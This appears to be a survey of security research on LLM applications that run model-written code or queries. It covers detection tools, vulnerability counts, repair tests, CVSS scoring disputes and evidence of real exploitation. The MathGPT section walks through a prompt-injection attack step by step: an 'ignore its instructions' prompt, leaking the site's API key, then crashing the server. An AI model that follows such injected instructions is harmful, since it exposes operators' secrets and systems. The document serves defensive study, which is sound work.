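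He et al. tested TaintP2X on 35 known flaws. It found 27 and LLMSmith found 17, but most of that gap comes from flaws LLMSmith was not built to find. On the 22 code-injection entries, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. Those entries include the duplicate CVEs for PALChain and Vanna, so the test contains fewer separate mistakes than entries.

The researchers then scanned 4,772 GitHub repositories that had at least 50 stars and contained both a model call and a sink. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 repositories (1.6%). Of these paths, 74 led to code or command execution, including 31 that ended in `exec` and 19 in `eval`.

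One was in AnyNode, an add-on for the visual workflow tool ComfyUI that runs model-written Python. Its blocklist covered `eval` and `exec` but did not cover one way of opening files, which the researchers used to create a file on the server.

The real number of flaws could be higher or lower than 101. In the researchers' review, 78 of 114 flagged items were genuine. They reported 40 cases to developers, who confirmed seven and had fixed five by the time the paper appeared. TaintP2X also has trouble following code that Python selects or loads at run time, which is common in agents. For example, it missed the flaw in LangChain's dataframe agents.

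### PRISM: estimate what survives the model

Xu and colleagues try to fill the gap itself. Their system, PRISM, splits the problem in two:

```
flagged(input, sink) ⇔ reaches(input, reply) ∧ reaches(reply, sink)
```

For the first part, the researchers collected 8,119 examples of an input and the model's reply from open-source Python applications. They classified these with 25 labels, such as "translation", "yes/no decision" and "code snippet". Three language models assigned the labels independently, discussed their disagreements and kept any label that at least two supported. PRISM treats an input as blocked only if all its labels mean that the model ignored it, refused it or lacked the information or ability to use it. Only 7% of inputs met this condition. For the second part, another model reads the source code to determine whether the reply can reach the sink.

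The researchers tested PRISM on a random tenth of the collection, keeping only the 62 files that contained a sink. Three reviewers judged every input-sink pair and found 22 of the files vulnerable, including seven with code injection and five with command injection. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real, recall is the share of real pairs that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

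| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model the whole question at once (four models) | 58.1–69.6% | 39.1–68.2% | 50.0–62.8% |
| PRISM (same four models for the second part) | 69.7–73.5% | 88.2–93.6% | 78.6–81.7% |

PRISM clearly does better than asking a model the whole question, but the labels may not be the main reason. They rule out few inputs, so much of the gain could come from asking the model a narrower question about code. The paper doesn't report a version that asks this question without the labels, which would show how much they contribute.

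The labels also describe how a model treated ordinary inputs, because the system that collected the examples filled each gap in a prompt with a plausible value. An attacker would choose a very different value. The reviewers judged that an attacker could still use four of the 30 pairs whose labels included "ignored".

The result can also depend on the model. Xu and colleagues ran a second test on six flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and PRISM correctly classified all six before and after the fix. The researchers had looked at more OpenClaw flaws, but they could no longer exploit the others because the models' safety training stopped the attacks. One of the six fixes worked because the model now refused the request. A developer who switches models would have to repeat such an analysis.

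PRISM's labels are most useful for deciding what to review first. An input could reach a sink in 52 of the 61 pairs where it contributed to generated program code, but in none of the 11 pairs where the model only summarised it.

### Counts from public records

Published security advisories rarely record whether an attack goes through the model. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related terms. Code injection (CWE-94) was the most common weakness, appearing in 24 advisories (about 8%). Nearly a fifth of the advisories for Python packages had no fix when collected.

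The researchers also labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks. Thirty-seven fell into more than one category. Eighteen involved prompt injection, 12 involved improper output handling, and 10 involved both. Those 10 most closely match the route from injected text to a sink, although the sink could also be a web page that displays the model's output. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding mistake specific to LLM software.

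*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* presents LiLCVE, a dataset that defines vulnerabilities partly by the model's role. The researchers gathered 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components and kept 116 they considered relevant to LLMs. Only 41 of these vulnerabilities require the model for an attack. In 20 of the 41, the application runs code or an expression that the model wrote. Langroid's `LanceDocChatAgent`, for example, passed a model-written expression to the `eval` function in pandas (CVE-2025-46725).

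*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025), by Shen, Dai and colleagues, covers 221 vulnerabilities in 50 components, according to LiLCVE's comparison of datasets. That comparison doesn't separate code execution from SQL injection.

The other studies do allow at least a partial split:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Code or command execution | SQL and other queries | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
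| Fengyu Liu and colleagues | 35 flaws in 20 running agents | 19 through `eval`, `exec` or `subprocess.run` | Included under "Other" | 16 |
| He and colleagues | 101 paths in 4,772 repositories | 74 | 1 | 26 |
| Xu and colleagues | 22 vulnerable files among 62 with a sink | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Shifat and colleagues | Weaknesses listed in 295 advisories | 24 for code; 22 and 19 under two command-injection entries | 11 | Many; one advisory can list several |
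| LiLCVE | 41 flaws that need the model, from 2,888 records | 20 | 7 | 14 |

Code execution is the largest category wherever the researchers counted only flaws that pass through a model. LiLCVE probably contains more than 20 RCE flaws, because its other categories also include some, such as one in the code that vLLM, a program for running models, uses to read tool calls.

Reported counts of SQL injection vary much more. TaintP2X found one case in thousands of repositories, while Xu and colleagues found it in as many files as code injection. TaintP2X's count is probably low because the tool misses cases, as it did in its earlier test, where it missed three of the seven known SQL flaws.

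None of these fractions estimates how likely a typical LLM application is to be vulnerable. The 1.6% from TaintP2X applies to repositories that already contained a model call and a sink. AgentFuzz found flaws in 70% of the agents it tested, but these were 20 popular projects with many tools, and it looked for several kinds of flaw.

### Can models repair these flaws?

LiLCVE also tested automatic repair by combining five repair tools with four models and giving each combination a description of a flaw. A patch counted as successful if it blocked several versions of the attack and kept the application working. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need the model, compared with about 37% of the other LLM-related flaws in the dataset.

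Code-execution flaws were easier to repair than most of the other types. Across all combinations of coding tool and model, about 34% of attempts to repair them succeeded, compared with 12% for flaws in generated database queries. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 15 of the 20 code-execution flaws. The developers suggest that a call to `exec` or `eval` gives the repair tool an obvious place to make the change.

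Many failed patches were filters. In one LlamaIndex flaw (CVE-2024-12911), a model-written query could use SQLite's `ATTACH` command to create files. A repair tool tried to block the word, much like this:

```python
import re
re.search(r"\battach\b", "select attach from messages")   # finds a match
```

The query only reads a column named "attach", but the filter would reject it. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that blocks the action itself, however the query is worded.

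A repair that passes this test may still be weak. The developers kept only attack versions that the official patch blocks, so a patch no better than the official one would pass, even if attackers can bypass the official one. The repair rates are also likely to be out of date. With OpenHands, the older GPT-4o repaired three of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 22, so newer models can probably repair more.

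### No comparable test of live applications

None of these studies repeats the test of 51 public applications. AgentFuzz attacked copies on the researchers' own server, TaintP2X and PRISM analysed source code, and the counts of advisories and CVEs came from published records. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attacked a working application in 2026, but they had built it themselves and left code injection out of their study.

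Local tests avoid the risk of harming users of someone else's server. But they leave out defenses that exist only in a deployment, such as query limits, a container around the whole application or a model newer than GPT-4o. They can also miss weaknesses that a particular host adds, such as running the application as root. The studies therefore show that developers kept writing this kind of flaw after 2023, but they don't measure how many public applications an attacker could take over today.

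## Severity scores, disputed responsibility and evidence of real attacks

An analysis tool can show that a model's reply reaches `exec`, but it can't determine whether the framework or the application's developer is at fault. Maintainers and researchers have disagreed about this since 2023, and the disagreement affects which flaws get a CVE and how severe they look.

### The maintainers' case and the researchers' reply

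On June 6, 2024, HiddenLayer reported two problems to LlamaIndex. One was that `safe_eval` let generated code load a malicious file through pandas. HiddenLayer's *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024) describes the other, which was in Evaporate, an integration that passes a function's text to `exec` and runs the function over pieces of documents.

LlamaIndex replied the same day. According to HiddenLayer, it considered all code in its experimental package exempt from CVEs because the risk was already known and the documentation warned developers about production use. It also exempted Evaporate because Evaporate clearly uses `exec`. Evaporate's source code includes a comment that there are "definitely security holes with this approach".

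AddSearch's *Security Policy*, a copy of LlamaIndex's policy, excludes the experimental package only from bug bounties, which are payments for reporting vulnerabilities. That is easy to defend, because researchers could otherwise claim a payment for each new way to run code in a tool that runs code. A CVE has a different purpose, which is to let someone who has never read the policy learn from a scanner that an installed package is dangerous.

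LangChain took a similar position. It announced the separate package for components with CVEs under the title "Goodbye CVEs, Hello `langchain_experimental`". On the package's download page, LangChain warns that parts of the code may be dangerous if run outside a sandbox, and that code without a security notice may also need precautions. It tells developers to consult their security team before using the package in production.

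LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2026, covers its open-source projects with roughly 50,000 or more downloads a day but excludes `langchain_experimental` as non-production. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted 2,525,202 downloads of that package in a month, or about 84,000 a day. Automated builds probably account for many of these, so the figure is a poor measure of how many applications use the package, but it is very likely that some use it in production.

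Researchers give more weight to defaults, because a library's default setting applies in every application whose developer doesn't change it. JFrog's description of the Vanna flaw, as INCIBE reproduces it, and Eric-b's report on PandasAI both concern default settings.

Snyk's *langchain-experimental@0.0.51 vulnerabilities* lists arbitrary code execution as a vulnerability, but notes that LangChain clearly documents the risk and that the correct mitigation is a sandbox.

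### Advertised and hidden code execution

The maintainers' argument is strongest for LangChain's Python REPL tool. The tool exists only to run Python, and a developer must now turn on `allow_dangerous_code` before an agent can use it. A developer who then gives strangers access without a sandbox bears most of the blame.

The argument is weaker when a framework filters code before running it, because a bypass is then a flaw in a protection the framework offered. "Already known" is therefore a more convincing answer for Evaporate's plain `exec` than for `safe_eval`.

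The argument that developers are responsible for isolating generated code mostly fails for a chart or a search filter, because developers who don't know about the danger can't isolate it. Microsoft treated the search filter flaw in Semantic Kernel as a vulnerability and fixed it in the framework. Vanna's chart function is a less clear case, because the hardening guide explains the danger.

LangChain's current rules, published on the bug-reporting site Intigriti, make much the same distinction. LangChain does not accept prompt injection as a vulnerability on its own, only as a means of exploiting a flaw in a framework's code. It also excludes flaws that appear only after someone relaxes a secure default setting.

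If other projects used these rules, the hotel search would qualify, and Vanna's chart function probably would too, because it was dangerous with its default settings. LangChain's dataframe agent would not. Langflow would be at fault for its CSV Agent, because it turned on the dangerous setting for its users. The rules also exclude deprecated features and archived repositories, however good the report is, so they can't be used to judge whether old code is safe to keep running.

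### Why one Vanna flaw has two scores

CVE-2024-5565 and CVE-2024-5826 describe essentially the same flaw in Vanna's chart function, but the first has a CVSS score of 8.1 and the second 9.8. The full scoring strings, in NVD's data for the first and GitLab's entry for the second, differ only in attack complexity, which JFrog rated high for the first and which is rated low for the second.

Both scores assume that an attacker can strike over a network, needs no account and no help from a victim, and can do the maximum damage to secrecy, integrity and availability. With those choices fixed, the formula reduces to this:

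```
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × complexity × 0.85 × 0.85
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87
score          = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal
```

Low complexity has a weight of 0.77, so the score is 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds to 9.8. High complexity has a weight of 0.44, so the score is 2.22 + 5.87 = 8.09, which rounds to 8.1.

High complexity means that success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. JFrog may have counted the model as one of these conditions, since it might not write the requested line. The case for low complexity is that an attacker can keep rewording the prompt. The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the organisation that owns CVSS, also tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target's general configuration and default defenses. The guide predates applications of this kind, and both readings seem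 defensible.

HiddenLayer's two LlamaIndex advisories also differ in whether they score the attack as network or local. The Evaporate problem scored 8.8 as a network attack, and the `safe_eval` problem scored 7.8 as a local one. FIRST recommends "local" for attacks that arrive in a malicious file, even if the victim downloads it, which fits HiddenLayer's example of a malicious table. The same code would score 9.8 for an attack typed into a public chatbot, because the attacker would need neither a table nor a victim to load it.

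### What a library's score leaves out

A library doesn't run on any particular server, so anyone scoring a vulnerability in one has to assume a deployment. The base score in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* is based on the reasonable worst-case impact across deployments. FIRST also warns that the score measures severity and isn't enough on its own to assess risk.

CVSS lets a developer recalculate the score for a real installation. The scores below were calculated for four ways of deploying Vanna's old chart function, all with low attack complexity.

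| Deployment | Score |
|---|---|
| Public page, code runs in the host process | 9.8 |
| Users must log in, code runs in the host process | 8.8 |
| Public page, code runs in a sandbox where an attacker can do little damage | 7.3 |
| Users must log in, and the code runs in such a sandbox | 6.3 |

Even 7.3 probably overstates the risk in a sandbox that holds one public table and has no network connection. Replacing the chart function with one that returns an empty string removes this route to `exec`, but a scanner would still report 9.8.

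The dispute over responsibility also comes up in scoring. FIRST tells analysts to assume whatever configuration an attack needs, as long as it is reasonable. A non-default setting that the vendor says never to use is not reasonable. Vanna's defaults plainly are. LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` is harder to judge, because LangChain warns about the setting but also requires it for the agent to work.

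### MathGPT

The best-known demonstration on a public service involved MathGPT, a website that answered maths questions. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, MathGPT used GPT-3 to turn each question into Python, ran the code, and displayed the code and the answer. AVID's entry is dated March 31, 2023, five days before LLMMathChain's first CVE became public.

PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* attributes the attack to Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp and lists the steps. Stumpp saw the code MathGPT displayed and suspected that it ran whatever GPT-3 wrote. To check, Stumpp told MathGPT to ignore its instructions and print "Hello World", which it did. A second prompt made it display the server's environment variables, including the site's GPT-3 key. Stumpp then requested an endless calculation in a third prompt, and the site stopped responding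 until the server restarted.

After Stumpp reported the problem, the teams behind MathGPT and its host, Streamlit, replaced the key and began filtering certain prompts. Replacing the key dealt with the leak, but attackers can try other wording to get past a prompt filter.

The case appears in ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) introduced it among "incidents" that users or researchers had discovered, but the ATLAS record classes it as an exercise. "Exercise" is more accurate because a researcher carried out the attack and reported it, although the outage was real. ATLAS also classes the tests by Liu and colleagues as an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's *LLMSmith*. These cases show that the attack works on live websites, but they are not evidence that criminals use it.

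### Estimates of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone, anywhere on the internet, will try to exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. A score of 15% therefore doesn't mean that a particular server has a 15% chance of being attacked.

In August 2026, OpenCVE listed an EPSS estimate of 15.0% for Vanna's CVE-2024-5565, up from about 4% in July 2025. The estimate for CVE-2024-5826 was less than 1%, down from 7.5% in April. CVE-2024-5826 thus had the lower estimate, although its severity score is higher. Both CVEs involve attacks on the same `exec`, so the gap can't reflect a difference in danger. It more likely comes from the data attached to each CVE number, such as how often other sites mention it.

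OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) gives a higher estimate for Langflow's CSV Agent, 33.7% in June 2026. This estimate is a good reason to upgrade quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone has attacked the agent.

### Confirmed attacks took other routes

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have used. According to OpenCVE's records from June and August 2026, the catalogue did not include either Vanna CVE or the CSV Agent flaw. In June, it also included none of the four CVEs that *langchain langchain-experimental Vulnerabilities* counted for LangChain's experimental package, and none of the 29 that *llama_index* counted for LlamaIndex. Public exploits existed for 26 of those 29.

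One source reports real attacks through model-written code. On April 24, 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *#VU127533 Code Injection in Langflow* (2026) marked the CSV Agent flaw as exploited in the wild, but gave no victim, date or other evidence. A day earlier, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), a module for Langflow had appeared in Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks. The label may reflect that release rather than an actual attack. In February, CISA had found only a proof of concept, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), and the flaw was still absent from the KEV catalogue in June.

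Attackers have certainly targeted Langflow by other means:

| Langflow flaw | How attackers get in | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | They send Python straight to a public web address, and Langflow passes it to `exec` | In KEV since March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | They abuse lax rules about which websites may use a logged-in user's session | In KEV since May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | They upload a file whose name leads outside the intended folder | VulnCheck, a security company, saw attackers write test files in June 2026 |
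| CVE-2026-9198 | They combine several API functions without logging in | In KEV since August 2026 |

The first of these comes closest to the flaws in model-written code. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, explains that the attacker supplies the Python directly and Langflow runs it without a sandbox. Many prompt attacks reach the same sink, but here the attacker does not need a model to generate the code. VPN Central's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* covers the second flaw, The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* the third, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) the fourth. CISA added another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, to the catalog in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited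 Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026).

Attackers had little reason to use a prompt on these servers, because a direct request works the same way every time, while a prompt may fail if the model refuses or rewrites the code. Upgrading to Langflow 1.8.0, which fixed the CSV Agent, is not enough, because CVE-2026-9198 affects versions up to and including 1.10.0.

These records contain no confirmed case of criminals breaking into a server through model-generated code, but such an attack would be easy to miss. The prompt reaches the server as an ordinary chat message, and a decoy server would need a working model behind it to record the whole attack. KEV also lists only flaws with a CVE. If an attacker used a prompt to steal keys from a company's self-built chatbot, the company would usually have no CVE to report. The ATLAS record for MathGPT has none either.
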